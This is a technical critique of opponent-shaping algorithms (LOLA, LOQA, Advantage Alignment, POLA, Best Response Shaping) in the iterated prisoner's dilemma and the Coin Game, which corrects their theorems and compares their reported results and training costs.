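$$\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{t}a_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{t}b_l\Big)=\sum_{S=0}^{t}\sum_{k=0}^{S}a_k\,b_{S-k}.$$

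At $t=1$, the left-hand side is $a_0b_0+a_0b_1+a_1b_0+a_1b_1$. The right-hand side has $a_0b_0$ for $S=0$ and $a_0b_1+a_1b_0$ for $S=1$, but is missing $a_1b_1$. The version that Duque and colleagues submitted for review contains the same identity.

The rule is correct for two infinite series, where every product appears on some diagonal. When the sums stop at $t$, it keeps only the pairs whose step numbers add up to $t$ or less. For a reward at step 15, it keeps 136 of the 256 pairs.

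The missing pairs matter a great deal for reciprocity. Suppose the opponent defects at step 9, and the agent retaliates at step 10, where the opponent loses 2 points. The step numbers sum to 19, which is more than 10, so the identity drops the pair that links the retaliation to the defection. From step 2 onwards, it drops every such pair of consecutive moves. The same mistake causes the strange timing in Theorem 1, because $k-t$ is what remains after grouping the pairs by the sum of their step numbers.

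### What is true about LOLA

LOLA does contain the product of advantages that Theorem 1 was meant to show, with the right term and the right grouping. The result is exact in the simplest case, where the game has two actions and the opponent's policy has one parameter per state, which the logistic function turns into a probability of cooperating. This case includes a prisoner's dilemma in which the players remember only the last round.

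Group the pairs by the later of their two steps. The opponent's rewards from that step onwards then turn into its advantage at that step, by the usual argument for subtracting a baseline. What remains is how each of the opponent's past actions lines up with $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$, the direction in which the opponent's learning would help the agent most. For the action at step $k$ this is $w_k\bar A^1_k$, where $\bar A^1_k$ is the agent's advantage averaged over the agent's own simultaneous move and

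$$w_k=d(s_k)\,y_k(1-y_k).$$

Here $d(s_k)$ is the discounted frequency of the state and $y_k$ is the opponent's probability of cooperating in it. The pairs in which the opponent moved before the agent give

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\sum_{k<t}w_k\,\bar A^1_k\Big)A^2_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

This is the agent's past multiplied by the opponent's present, with the same $\gamma^t$ as in the corrected derivation of Advantage Alignment. However, LOLA weights the opponent's past actions unequally, while Advantage Alignment gives them all the same weight. LOLA's factor $y(1-y)$ is 0.25 when the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and about 0.01 when it cooperates 99 per cent of the time. A small learning step hardly changes a probability already close to 0 or 1, so LOLA gives its agent little incentive to influence it.

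LOLA also includes pairs that Advantage Alignment leaves out. Pairs in which both players move at the same step capture the immediate effect that Advantage Alignment's derivation ignores. Pairs in which the agent moved earlier than the opponent reward the agent for steering the game towards states where it will benefit from the opponent's learning.

LOLA performs Advantage Alignment with uneven weights plus some additional terms, at least in small games. No comparably simple formula follows for neural networks, because a learning step in one state changes the opponent's behaviour in others. Duque and colleagues also extend their claim to LOLA's variations, which the theorem doesn't cover. COLA, for example, replaces the naive learning step that the calculation depends on.

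### Theorem 2 and the weight on surprising actions

Theorem 2 says that LOQA's shaping term is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}\big(1-\tilde\pi^2(b_k|s_k)\big)A^1_k\Big)A^2_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

Apart from the factor $1-\tilde\pi^2$, this is the printed Advantage Alignment formula. The overall structure of the proof is sound. LOQA's shortcut gives $(1-\tilde\pi^2)\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2$ in place of Advantage Alignment's $\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2$, and the remaining steps are the same for both methods. The theorem therefore has the same extra discount factors and approximations as the original derivation, but it adds no new mistake.

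Duque and colleagues describe the two terms as "differing only by a scalar term". This holds for each past step separately, but the factor varies between steps and sits inside the sum. If the modelled opponent picks between two actions at random, the factor is always 1/2 and $\beta$ can absorb it. If the opponent has many actions, all unlikely, the factor is always close to 1. The two methods diverge when the opponent has a few actions and a strong preference among them.

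Suppose that the opponent cooperates 90 per cent of the time, as the model predicts, and that its cooperation is worth 2 points to the agent. If we ignore discounting and the agent's own moves, each cooperation adds 0.2 to the agent's past total in Advantage Alignment, and each defection subtracts 1.8. LOQA multiplies each amount by one minus the predicted probability of the action, so a cooperation adds only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, while a defection subtracts 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62.

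After fifteen cooperations and one defection, the total is +1.2 in Advantage Alignment and −1.32 in LOQA. The shaping term therefore favours helping the opponent in Advantage Alignment and hurting it in LOQA. Offsetting one defection takes nine cooperations in Advantage Alignment and 81 in LOQA. Even an opponent that behaves exactly as predicted lowers LOQA's total by an average of 0.144 a round, which is the incentive for harshness shown earlier in LOQA's estimate. With an opponent that mostly defects, the distortion reverses, and a single cooperation outweighs a long run of defections.

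Theorem 2 also assumes that the factor depends only on the state and the action. In LOQA's program, it also depends on the opponent's sampled return, and therefore on everything that happens later. Replacing the opponent's returns with its advantages is then not exact, because the factor and the later rewards vary together. The theorem describes LOQA with an accurate Q-value in its softmax, but the program uses a noisy estimate.

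### Theorem 3 and the two kinds of advantage

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can earn more by changing only their own policy. According to Theorem 3, the shaping term is zero there, so Advantage Alignment leaves the policies unchanged.

The proof relies on the lemma that at an equilibrium, every action a player uses has an advantage of zero. The lemma is correct for $Q^1(s,a)$, the value of the agent's action averaged over the opponent's actions, because if the agent used two actions with different values, it could gain by dropping the worse one.

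But Advantage Alignment multiplies joint-action advantages, $A^1(s,a,b)$ and $A^2(s,a,b)$, which also depend on what the other player did. An equilibrium doesn't require the agent to be indifferent to the opponent's choice. The agent's past total records how the opponent has treated it, so it would be strange if that total were always zero.

The final step of the proof makes a separate error by averaging the product of advantages over all possible games before multiplying by $\nabla\log\pi$. This average is a fixed number at each step, so multiplying it by $\nabla\log\pi$ gives a term that averages to zero for every policy. If the update had this form, the shaping term would vanish and Advantage Alignment would be ordinary policy gradient.

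The theorem does hold for *pure* equilibria, in which both players' policies are deterministic. In each state that comes up, only one pair of actions ever occurs, so the value of the state is the value of that pair and both joint-action advantages are zero. The same is true of any two deterministic policies, whether or not they are in equilibrium.

### Chicken at its mixed equilibrium

Repeated chicken is a counterexample. If both drivers swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, they crash and get −4 each. Against an opponent that goes straight with probability $z$, swerving earns $-z$ and going straight earns $1-5z$, which are equal at $z=1/4$. So two players who each go straight with probability 1/4 every round, whatever happened before, are in equilibrium, and each averages −0.25 a round.

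Suppose the agent's policy has a separate parameter for each outcome of the last round, and at the equilibrium all of them give the same probability. The ordinary policy gradient is zero there, but the shaping term is nonzero.

| Last round (agent, opponent) | How often it occurs | Agent's advantage in it | Push towards going straight next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, swerve | 56% | 0.25 | −0.053 |
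| Swerve, straight | 19% | −0.75 | +0.053 |
| Straight, swerve | 19% | 1.25 | −0.088 |
| Straight, straight | 6% | −3.75 | +0.088 |

The right-hand column gives the shaping term for the parameter that controls the agent's behaviour after that outcome, with $\beta=1$ and the factor $\gamma^t$ left out. Going straight instead of swerving lowers the opponent's payoff by 2 points on average. The formula multiplies this effect by the agent's advantage in the previous round. Advantages from rounds before that average to zero because no round affects the next.

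The agent becomes less likely to go straight after the opponent has swerved and more likely to do so after the opponent has gone straight. It moves away from the equilibrium towards reciprocity, so Theorem 3 is false. The result holds under each of the program's discounting schemes, since they all give the last round a positive weight. It also holds after averaging over the agent's own last move, as the exact derivation requires. Only the agent's memory is essential, because if the agent had a single probability for all situations, the four entries would add up to zero.

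Both players gain by leaving. If they switch to going straight 30 per cent of the time after the other went straight and 20 per cent of the time after the other swerved, they crash less often, and each player's average payoff rises from −0.25 to about −0.20 a round.

### Should a shaping method preserve equilibria?

LOLA moves players away from equilibria too, sometimes with worse results. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* demonstrates this with two riders on a tandem who face opposite directions. They apply forces $x$ and $y$ to their pedals, and each wants to minimise

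$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y.$$

Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but they only move coherently if one of them pedals backwards. Any pair with $x+y=1$ is an equilibrium, where the two losses average 0. A LOLA player pushes harder because it expects the other to ease off. When both players do this with a learning rate of 0.1, $x+y$ settles at 4/3 and the average loss rises to 4/9.

The remedy in that paper, *Stable Opponent Shaping* (SOS), keeps both of LOLA's second-order terms and multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1. The multiplier shrinks when the shaping term pulls too strongly against LookAhead's direction, or when the players are close to a point where their ordinary gradients are all zero. Alistair Letcher and his co-authors proved that SOS converges to stable points of this kind if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. In the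 prisoner's dilemma, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as reliably as LOLA.

The value of such a guarantee depends on how good the equilibria it preserves are. Always defecting is an equilibrium of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cooperates against a constant defector gets −3 instead of −2. A method that preserved every equilibrium would leave two defectors defecting forever, which is the outcome opponent shaping is supposed to avoid. In this game, Letcher's group chose a small value for the distance at which SOS starts to suppress shaping, to keep it from settling at poor equilibria.

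Advantage Alignment has no such switch, but its shaping term shrinks as play becomes predictable, and is zero when both players always defect. Suppose both players cooperate 1 per cent of the time, whatever happened before, and set $\beta=0.5$ with the weighting derived earlier. The combined update pushes the agent to cooperate more after the opponent cooperates, but this push is only about 0.0001 a round, because the opponent rarely cooperates and the agent rarely cooperates in response. The push to cooperate less after the opponent defects is a hundred times stronger. The agent moves towards reciprocity, but so slowly that it may never reach it.

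Duque and colleagues' training setup partly protects against this with an entropy bonus, a small reward for unpredictable behaviour. Its coefficient is 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.1 in the Coin Game. The bonus pushes an agent back towards randomness as its policy gets close to deterministic, so training can't settle exactly on mutual defection, or on tit-for-tat either.

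## How do the trained agents play the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game?

All three methods train agents that play roughly tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, their agents mostly leave each other's coins alone and stop cooperating with a player who takes everything. The set-ups differ too much to rank the methods by these results. In a harder test, a search program looked for the most profitable way to play against a trained agent. It found ways to exploit POLA agents but not Best Response Shaping agents. The LOQA and Advantage Alignment papers don't report this test.

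### Three versions of the prisoner's dilemma

| | LOQA | Best Response Shaping | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds per game | 50 | 6 | 16 |
| Discount factor | 0.96 | 1 | 0.9 |
| What the agent remembers | Last round | Last round | Whole game |
| Form of the policy | Five numbers | Small neural network | Recurrent neural network |
| Opponents in training | Itself | Tree search and itself | Earlier versions of itself |
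| Learned policy | Close to tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | Close to tit-for-tat |

Aghajohari and colleagues gave the LOQA agent one adjustable number for the opening move and one for each of the four outcomes of the previous round. A sigmoid function turns each number into a probability of cooperating. The trained agent was likely to cooperate at the start and after the opponent cooperated, and unlikely to cooperate after the opponent defected. The paper lists ten random seeds for its experiments, but the caption for the chart of these probabilities describes a single agent.

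The Best Response Shaping agent distinguished the same five situations but used a two-layer network, because Aghajohari and colleagues wanted to show that their method can train neural networks. It learned tit-for-tat across ten runs.

Advantage Alignment had the hardest learning problem of the three, because its agent could react to anything earlier in the game. Duque and colleagues measured how often their agents cooperated after each combination of moves in the previous round, averaged over ten runs. The pattern closely resembled tit-for-tat.

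An average of this kind can't rule out more complicated behaviour. For example, a recurrent network can learn to count rounds and defect in the last one, when its opponent can no longer punish it. An agent that played tit-for-tat for 15 rounds and always defected in the 16th would still cooperate 93 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, because it would cooperate in 14 of its 15 replies.

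For the prisoner's dilemma, all three papers report the learned policies but not their scores against other strategies. They report such scores only for the Coin Game.

### Why LOQA stops short of tit-for-tat

The LOQA agent's probabilities stop short of 0 and 1. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect this is because of the softmax in their model of the opponent and because the games become less varied once both players cooperate.

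The softmax always leaves the modelled opponent some chance of defecting, but that doesn't directly limit how reliably the agent itself cooperates. The toy game from the earlier sections suggests an indirect link. Suppose the agent always defects after a defection and cooperates with probability $p$ after a cooperation. At $\gamma=0.96$, the modelled opponent cooperates with probability

$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-1.92p}},$$

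and the agent averages $-2+(2-p)\,y$ a round. This is highest at $p\approx0.72$, where the agent gets −1.24, compared with −1.28 at $p=1$. Beyond that point, extra cooperation costs the agent more than it gains from the opponent's slightly kinder behaviour.

This explanation gets weaker as training goes on. The toy game assumes that the opponent's later moves don't depend on what happens now, but two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other after a single defection. In an endless game, the player who defects first then gets 0, −3, 0, −3 and so on, which is worth −36.7, while continued cooperation is worth −25. With that gap, the softmax gives defection a probability of less than 1 in 100,000, so this explanation can't account for what limits an agent that has nearly reached tit-for-tat.

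The step size may matter more. LOQA's settings list the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, and Adam typically changes each number by no more than about the learning rate per update. If the agent starts near 50 per cent and makes one update per iteration, then in 4,500 iterations a number can move by about 4.5, which corresponds to a probability of 99 per cent. If noise cancels half of that movement, the agent only gets to 90 per cent. (The text gives the length of training as 4,500 iterations, but the chart's caption gives 7,000, which would raise these figures to 99.9 and 97 per cent.)

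The loss of variety affects retaliation. A shortage of defections explains why training no longer strengthens retaliation, but not why retaliation declines. With a separate number for each situation, the number for a situation that never occurs should not change.

One possible cause is the ordinary policy gradient. Retaliating against a tit-for-tat opponent's accidental defection earns less than forgiving it (here −36.7 instead of −25), so each rare accident pushes the agent toward forgiving. The shaping term has the opposite effect, but it depends on critics that are now trained on few defections and may no longer predict their consequences well.

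It's also unclear how the games could have become so uniform. The settings list an "epsilon greedy" value of 0.2, which normally means a player picks a random action a fifth of the time. In a 50-round game, each player would then defect by accident about five times. Perhaps the value applied only to part of the training.

Advantage Alignment's training includes two sources of defections that LOQA's prisoner's dilemma runs lacked. One is the entropy bonus, which LOQA set to zero for this game. The other is the agent replay buffer, which stores past copies of the agent to use as opponents. According to the settings, training added a copy at every iteration and drew every opponent from the buffer, so the agent could keep facing early copies that hadn't yet learned to cooperate.

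### What small deviations cost

A policy that resembles tit-for-tat can score much worse than exact tit-for-tat when it plays against itself. Suppose both players cooperate with probability $p$ in the opening round and after the other has cooperated, and with probability $q$ after the other has defected. If $c_t$ is each player's probability of cooperating in round $t$, then

$$c_{t+1}=q+(p-q)\,c_t .$$

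The table gives the average over 50 rounds for several values of $p$ and $q$. These are illustrative values, not measurements from the papers.

| Cooperates after cooperation ($p$) | Cooperates after defection ($q$) | Average cooperation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 81% | −1.19 |
| 95% | 5% | 59% | −1.41 |
| 95% | 30% | 86% | −1.14 |
| 99% | 30% | 97% | −1.03 |

With an error rate of 5 per cent in both situations, the pair cooperates only 59 per cent of the time, because each accidental defection usually leads to a long exchange of punishments. If the players forgive 30 per cent of defections, cooperation recovers much faster.

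An agent can be this forgiving because, in the toy game, the opponent still gains from cooperating as long as $p-q$ is above $1/(2\gamma)$, or 0.52 at LOQA's discount factor. With $p$ at 99 per cent, $q$ can be as high as 46 per cent. The gradual decline in LOQA's retaliation could therefore improve its score against itself at first, and become a weakness only if it continued.

### Scores in the Coin Game

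In the Coin Game league evaluations, frozen agents play each other and two fixed strategies: Always Defect, which takes the shortest path to every coin, and Always Cooperate, which goes only for coins of its own colour.

The LOQA and Best Response Shaping papers both use a three-by-three grid and games of 50 steps. The scores are average points per step.

| | LOQA paper | Best Response Shaping paper |
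|---|---|---|
| New method against itself | about 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Always Cooperate against itself | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| New method against Always Defect | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| POLA against Always Defect | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Both benchmark scores for Always Cooperate are slightly above 1/3 of a point, which Zhao and colleagues calculated as the best cooperative score, so small differences in the second decimal mean little. POLA gets the same score against Always Defect in both papers, which suggests that the two leagues are roughly comparable.

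In the Best Response Shaping league, POLA agents scored only 0.23 against each other. Each stolen coin lowers the pair's total score by 2 points, because the theft gives the pair −1 and the owner would have earned 1 by taking the coin. If theft explained the whole gap between these agents' scores and Always Cooperate's, a pair of POLA agents would steal about five or six coins in a 50-step game. A pair of LOQA agents would steal two or three, and a pair of Best Response Shaping agents fewer than one. Slow or wasted moves would also lower the scores, so the agents may steal fewer coins than these estimates.

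Against Always Defect, Always Cooperate never retaliates and scores −0.31. Two Always Defect players break even on average, so an agent that competed for every coin from the start should score about 0. POLA loses about a tenth as much as Always Cooperate, LOQA about a sixth and Best Response Shaping about a third. An agent that begins by cooperating can't avoid some loss, because it has to observe a theft before it can respond.

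Best Response Shaping therefore seems to cooperate more fully, while LOQA seems to resist constant defection better. This comparison is uncertain because the two kinds of agent never played each other and the Best Response Shaping scores come from only three training runs, compared with ten for LOQA. POLA had six runs in the same league as Best Response Shaping because its agents varied more.

Advantage Alignment agents played LOQA agents in one league, with ten runs of each method. Duque and colleagues report that the two methods perform similarly. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperate with themselves and with Always Cooperate, and Always Defect doesn't exploit them. The league's scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because its games lasted only 16 steps, enough for about ten coins, and the paper states a penalty of 3 points rather than 2.

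An agent earns fewer points by cooperating with Always Cooperate than by defecting against it. An agent that only maximizes its return could steal one coin, see no retaliation, and keep stealing. Agents trained against copies of themselves have little reason to learn this, because those copies usually retaliate against an unprovoked theft. Their restraint may come from a lack of experience with opponents that never retaliate rather than from a general tendency to be fair.

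### Which settings produced the LOQA scores?

The LOQA paper describes its Coin Game training inconsistently.

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.7 | 0.96 |
| Games per batch | 8,192 | 512 |
| Training time on one A100 | 2 hours | 15 minutes |

According to the appendix, Aghajohari and colleagues reduced the batch size to 512 for the league so they could run ten seeds faster, which partly explains the difference in batch size. The instructions published with their code also give 512 and ten seeds. The league scores therefore probably come from the smaller batches and the shorter training time. A longer run with 16 times as many games per batch would explain the figures in the main text, but the paper doesn't mention one.

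The paper doesn't explain why it uses two discount factors, 0.7 and 0.96. As calculated earlier, delayed punishment counts for much less at 0.7, which makes reciprocity harder to learn.

### Searching for a more profitable reply

Always Defect is a weak test of whether an agent can be exploited, because it never adapts. An agent that retaliates only after many thefts could pass, but a more careful opponent could still steal from it occasionally without triggering retaliation.

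Aghajohari and colleagues therefore tested Best Response Shaping and POLA agents against *Monte Carlo tree search*, a program that picks each move by simulating many possible continuations of the game. The program had access to the trained agent's policy, so it could simulate how the agent would respond to a theft. This approximates the best response to that agent. (The program couldn't play against itself, because each copy would have to simulate the other without end.)

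Against Best Response Shaping agents, the search cooperated, and both players scored close to what two Always Cooperate players get. Against all six POLA agents, it did better by stealing some of their coins.

The result for POLA is the stronger of the two because finding a way to exploit an agent proves that it is exploitable, while a failed search may only mean that the search wasn't good enough. A limited number of simulations can easily miss a theft whose benefit comes many moves later.

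A perfect best response would also steal at the very end of the game, when the agent has no time left to retaliate. One extra point over 50 steps adds only 0.02 to the average score, so we can't tell from these averages whether the search did this. "Full cooperation" therefore means only that any thefts were too few to noticeably change the scores.

POLA did better than Best Response Shaping against Always Defect but worse against the search. A good score against Always Defect therefore doesn't show that an agent can resist exploitation by an opponent that adapts. The LOQA and Advantage Alignment papers use this score as their main evidence that their agents resist exploitation.

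### How POLA and Best Response Shaping agents retaliate

Direct matches between the two kinds of agent help explain the search results. Aghajohari and colleagues had every POLA agent play 32 games against every Best Response Shaping agent and counted how often each cooperated in different situations. Cooperating here means leaving the other player's coin alone, and defecting means taking it.

| Situation | Best Response Shaping cooperates | POLA cooperates |
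|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 99.6% | 56% |
| After the opponent cooperated | 98.9% | 87% |
| After the opponent defected | 26% | 14% |
| After the agent cooperated and the opponent defected | 16% | 69% |

The bottom row covers thefts from an agent that had just cooperated. Best Response Shaping agents retaliated in 798 of 950 such cases, but POLA agents retaliated in only 22 of 72. An opponent could therefore usually steal from a cooperating POLA agent without immediate punishment, which is consistent with the search results.

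POLA's 14 per cent in the row above reflects continued stealing rather than strong retaliation. Best Response Shaping agents rarely stole from a POLA agent that had just cooperated. Most of their thefts came after POLA had stolen from them, and POLA usually went on stealing. This pattern also fits POLA's good score against Always Defect, since an agent that keeps stealing once both players have started loses little to a constant defector.

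These percentages describe play against one kind of opponent, and the 69 per cent figure comes from only 72 cases. The paper counts behaviour by "turns", which probably means coins rather than single steps, because the next coin after a theft appears at random and often takes two moves to reach. No player could retaliate on the next step 84 per cent of the time.

The six POLA agents also varied a great deal. Two exploited the other POLA agents and Always Cooperate but couldn't cooperate with themselves. The other four cooperated with themselves, but the two exploitative agents and the search took advantage of them. POLA's average of 0.23 against itself therefore combines two kinds of behaviour and may not describe any single agent well. The three Best Response Shaping agents all cooperated with themselves, with Always Cooperate and with the search.

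### Training without self-play or the replay buffer

LOQA agents trained without the agent replay buffer still learned reciprocity in the Coin Game, but less well. Best Response Shaping also worked without its buffer, so neither method needs one in a game this small. When Aghajohari and colleagues retrained LOQA without self-play, the agents also cooperated less with themselves and lost more to Always Defect than agents trained with the full method.

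In self-play, one network plays both sides, so the opponent tends to become responsive at about the same time as the agent. With two separate networks, one can learn to collect coins or retaliate before the other does, and may profit from stealing in the meantime. This could explain why the agents trained without self-play cooperated less, although the paper doesn't test it. According to the appendix, their overall performance was close to that of the full method.

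### Removing one sign case from Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues also trained four versions of Advantage Alignment in the Coin Game, each with one of the four sign cases removed from the shaping term. One version's shaping term left out every step at which the agent's past total and the opponent's current advantage were both positive. The paper charts the four versions' league scores but doesn't discuss them.

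A calculation for the prisoner's dilemma shows how much each case contributes at different stages of learning. Suppose that the game has gone well for the agent, that both players cooperate with probability $p$ in this situation, and that the current round doesn't affect later ones. The opponent's average advantage is then $2(1-p)$ when the agent cooperates and $-2p$ when it defects. Weighting these by how often each action occurs and by its effect on the policy gives a push towards cooperation proportional to

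$$2p(1-p)\big[(1-p)+p\big].$$

The $1-p$ in the brackets comes from the cooperative case, which reinforces kind actions, and the $p$ comes from the empathetic case, which discourages unkind ones. When the agent cooperates 10 per cent of the time, the cooperative case supplies 90 per cent of the push towards cooperation. At 90 per cent cooperation, the empathetic case supplies that share, because the agent mainly still has to learn not to defect.

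The same calculation applies to the push towards retaliation when the game has gone badly for the agent. If both players still cooperate with probability $q$, a share $1-q$ of the push comes from the vengeful case, which discourages kind actions, and a share $q$ comes from the spiteful case. As the agent learns to retaliate and $q$ falls, the vengeful case comes to account for most of the push.

Removing the cooperative case should therefore mainly make it harder for an agent that usually defects to start cooperating, while removing the empathetic case should mainly weaken cooperation the agent has already learned. For retaliation, the spiteful case matters most while the agent is too forgiving, and the vengeful case once it retaliates reliably. In each situation the remaining case still moves the agent toward reciprocity, so an agent with one case missing could still learn it, but more slowly.

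## Why do these methods scale better than differentiating through the opponent's updates?

LOQA and Advantage Alignment need only one batch of recorded games for each update. LOLA and POLA also have to simulate the opponent's learning and differentiate through it, which takes more games, more memory and more time. Best Response Shaping avoids the simulated learning steps but runs so many simulated games that its reported training time is longer than POLA's. In the LOQA paper's experiment on larger Coin Game grids, LOQA learned to reciprocate, but POLA and M-FOS didn't. However, the comparison wasn't independent, and it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from less demanding updates.

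### What one update involves

LOLA's shaping term contains a mixed second derivative for every pair of weights, one from each player. Two networks with 25,000 weights each have 625 million of these derivatives. LOLA uses only their product with a single vector, which automatic differentiation can compute without working out each derivative separately. This takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient, so one imagined learning step is practical. The computation grows when the agent looks further ahead or has to solve an optimisation problem at every update.

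POLA does both. In the Coin Game, Zhao and colleagues used 200 gradient steps for each POLA update, and each step began by simulating two of the opponent's learning steps. Each gradient step took three batches of games, so one update took 600 batches. When POLA had to model the opponent from its behaviour, it played another 200 batches of 2,000 games between updates to fit the model.

For M-FOS, Aghajohari and colleagues argue that the problem grows with the number of weights in the players' policies. This applies if M-FOS outputs all the weights of the agent's next policy. According to *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, in practice it outputs a vector that conditions the policy, and this vector doesn't have to grow with the network. The greater difficulty is the amount of experience M-FOS needs, since each move in the meta-game takes an episode followed by an update of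 the opponent. In the Coin Game settings that Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) list in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, M-FOS plays 16 episodes in a row before it updates, and its opponent makes 80 passes over the latest data between episodes.

| Method | Experience for one update of the agent | What the program differentiates through |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, from sampled games | 2 batches of games | One learning step of the opponent |
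| POLA | 600 batches | Two learning steps, repeated 200 times |
| M-FOS | 16 episodes in a row | The agent's own choices |
| Best Response Shaping | Games against the detective and itself, plus simulations | The detective and the simulated returns |
| LOQA | 1 batch | The opponent's sampled return |
| Advantage Alignment | 1 batch | The agent's log-probabilities |

With four possible moves, 16 continuations per move and four steps per continuation, Best Response Shaping simulates 256 steps for each step of the actual game. Training the detective takes additional computation.

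LOQA and Advantage Alignment need similar amounts of computation, although their formulas look different. LOQA's gradient is also a weighted sum of $\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t|s_t)$, with one weight per action, so it needs only one backward pass through the network. To compute the weights, LOQA pairs each of the opponent's actions with all the agent's later ones, which makes 1,225 pairs in a 50-step game, while Advantage Alignment keeps a running total. This arithmetic takes little time compared with running the networks.

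### Memory and sequential steps

To differentiate through a learning step, the program has to store the intermediate results of the games used to compute it. Two imagined steps and the games that follow them take about three times as much memory as one batch of games, and a hundred steps would take about a hundred times as much. POLA's 200 gradient steps don't add to this because the program can discard the stored results after each one. Zhao and colleagues still shortened their Coin Game episodes to save computation time and memory.

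LOQA and Advantage Alignment store one batch, however long the opponent would need to adapt, because they don't simulate its learning.

The opponent's learning steps also have to run in order, even though a graphics processor can play thousands of games at once. Each POLA update therefore requires 600 batches, one after another. LOQA's 6,000 training iterations in the Coin Game use as many batches as ten POLA updates. A POLA update changes the policy much more than a LOQA update does, so comparing the number of updates would be misleading, and Aghajohari and colleagues compare the methods by elapsed time instead.

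### Noise in the gradient

In the Coin Game, Foerster and colleagues had to estimate LOLA's derivatives from sampled games because the players' values have no exact formula with recurrent networks. Aghajohari and colleagues write that LOQA's estimates are less noisy because they contain no second-order gradient.

A calculation for the prisoner's dilemma (again not from the papers) suggests a different reason. In it, two players move at random for 50 rounds without discounting. The table shows how many games the program must average before the shaping term is as large as its standard deviation, for the parameter that controls how often the agent cooperates after the opponent has cooperated. For LOLA, the calculation assumes that the value of the opponent's cooperation to the agent is already known.

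| Estimate of the shaping term | Games needed |
|---|---|
| LOLA with raw rewards | about 2,100 |
| LOLA with the average reward subtracted | about 70 |
| LOLA with exact advantages | about 27 |
| Advantage Alignment with the derived weighting | about 22 |
| Advantage Alignment with the $1/(1+t)$ rule | about 8 |

Most of LOLA's noise here comes from using raw rewards. With exact advantages, LOLA needs almost as few games as Advantage Alignment, whose shaping term also multiplies two noisy quantities. The $1/(1+t)$ rule helps because it stops the total of past advantages from growing over the game. LOLA can use advantages through Loaded DiCE, so the lower noise isn't specific to methods without second derivatives. In practice, critics estimate the advantages, and the table doesn't include their errors.

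### Dependence on the opponent's parameters

The opponent update that LOLA predicts depends on how the opponent's policy is parameterized. For example, one opponent's log-odds of cooperating could be $\phi$ and another's $2\phi$. The two can play identically, but for the second the gradient is twice as large and each unit of $\phi$ moves the log-odds twice as far. The change in log-odds that LOLA predicts from the same games is therefore four times as large for the second opponent.

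POLA's penalty on changes in behaviour avoids dependence on how policies are parameterised, but it also creates an optimisation problem that takes a lot of computation to solve. LOQA and Advantage Alignment avoid this dependence without extra computation because they model the opponent using only Q-values. They also don't need the opponent's weights. The agent's own gradient step still depends on how its policy is parameterised, although PPO's clipping limits the effect.

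### Reported training times

These are the times that the papers report for the three-by-three Coin Game.

| Method | Training time |
|---|---|
| Best Response Shaping | 48 hours on half an A100 |
| POLA | 8 hours |
| LOQA | 2 hours or 15 minutes on an A100 |
| Advantage Alignment | 30 minutes on an A100 |

POLA's training time comes from the LOQA paper. LOQA trained 4 or 32 times as fast as POLA, depending on which of LOQA's two training times is right. Best Response Shaping can model an opponent that adapts fully, but it took three times as much processor time as POLA, counting each hour on its half processor as half an hour.

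Advantage Alignment doesn't appear to be faster than LOQA. Duque and colleagues say it reduces the computational burden, but they don't time the two methods against each other. The prisoner's dilemma runs took 50 minutes for Advantage Alignment and 15 for LOQA, though LOQA's policy was much simpler. All these figures are the lengths of full training runs, which may be longer than the agents needed.

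*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* gives computational scalability as one reason for choosing Advantage Alignment.

### The Coin Game on larger grids

To test how the methods scale, Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA, POLA and M-FOS on grids from three by three to seven by seven, with three random seeds for each. On a larger grid the coins are further away, so an agent needs a longer sequence of moves to collect one or to retaliate for a theft, and random play is less likely to produce that sequence.

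Scores per step also fall as the grid grows, because each coin takes longer to reach. The researchers therefore multiplied the average score per step by the greatest possible distance between a player and a coin. The edges of the grid wrap around, so this distance is 2 on the smallest grid and 6 on the largest. They set three thresholds for this *normalised return*, and an agent had to meet both conditions to pass.

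| Threshold | Against each other | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 0.05 | at least −1.2 |
| Medium | at least 0.1 | at least −0.5 |
| Strong | at least 0.2 | at least −0.2 |

The first condition is meant to rule out agents that always defect, and the second to rule out agents that always cooperate.

All LOQA runs passed the strong threshold on grids up to six by six, and two of the three passed it on the seven-by-seven grid. No POLA or M-FOS run passed it on any grid larger than three by three. LOQA also reached each threshold at least ten times faster than the other methods. POLA had up to 10 hours per run, while LOQA had no more than two.

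### How strong is the strong threshold?

The strong threshold requires less cooperation than its name suggests. On the smallest grid, a normalised return of 0.2 is 0.1 points per step, while two perfect cooperators get about 0.33. Two players who collect coins as quickly as perfect cooperators can take the wrong colour 35 per cent of the time and still meet the first condition, compared with 50 per cent for players who ignore colour.

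An agent can pass the weak threshold on this grid without ever retaliating. Always Cooperate scored −0.31 per step against Always Defect in the Best Response Shaping league, or −0.62 after normalising, which is well above the threshold of −1.2. It would narrowly fail the medium threshold.

Aghajohari and colleagues also took the results into account when choosing the thresholds. They designed the weak and medium thresholds so that every method could pass, and set the strong one high because LOQA scored much better on large grids. A run counts as passing the first time it reaches a threshold, even if it later gets worse.

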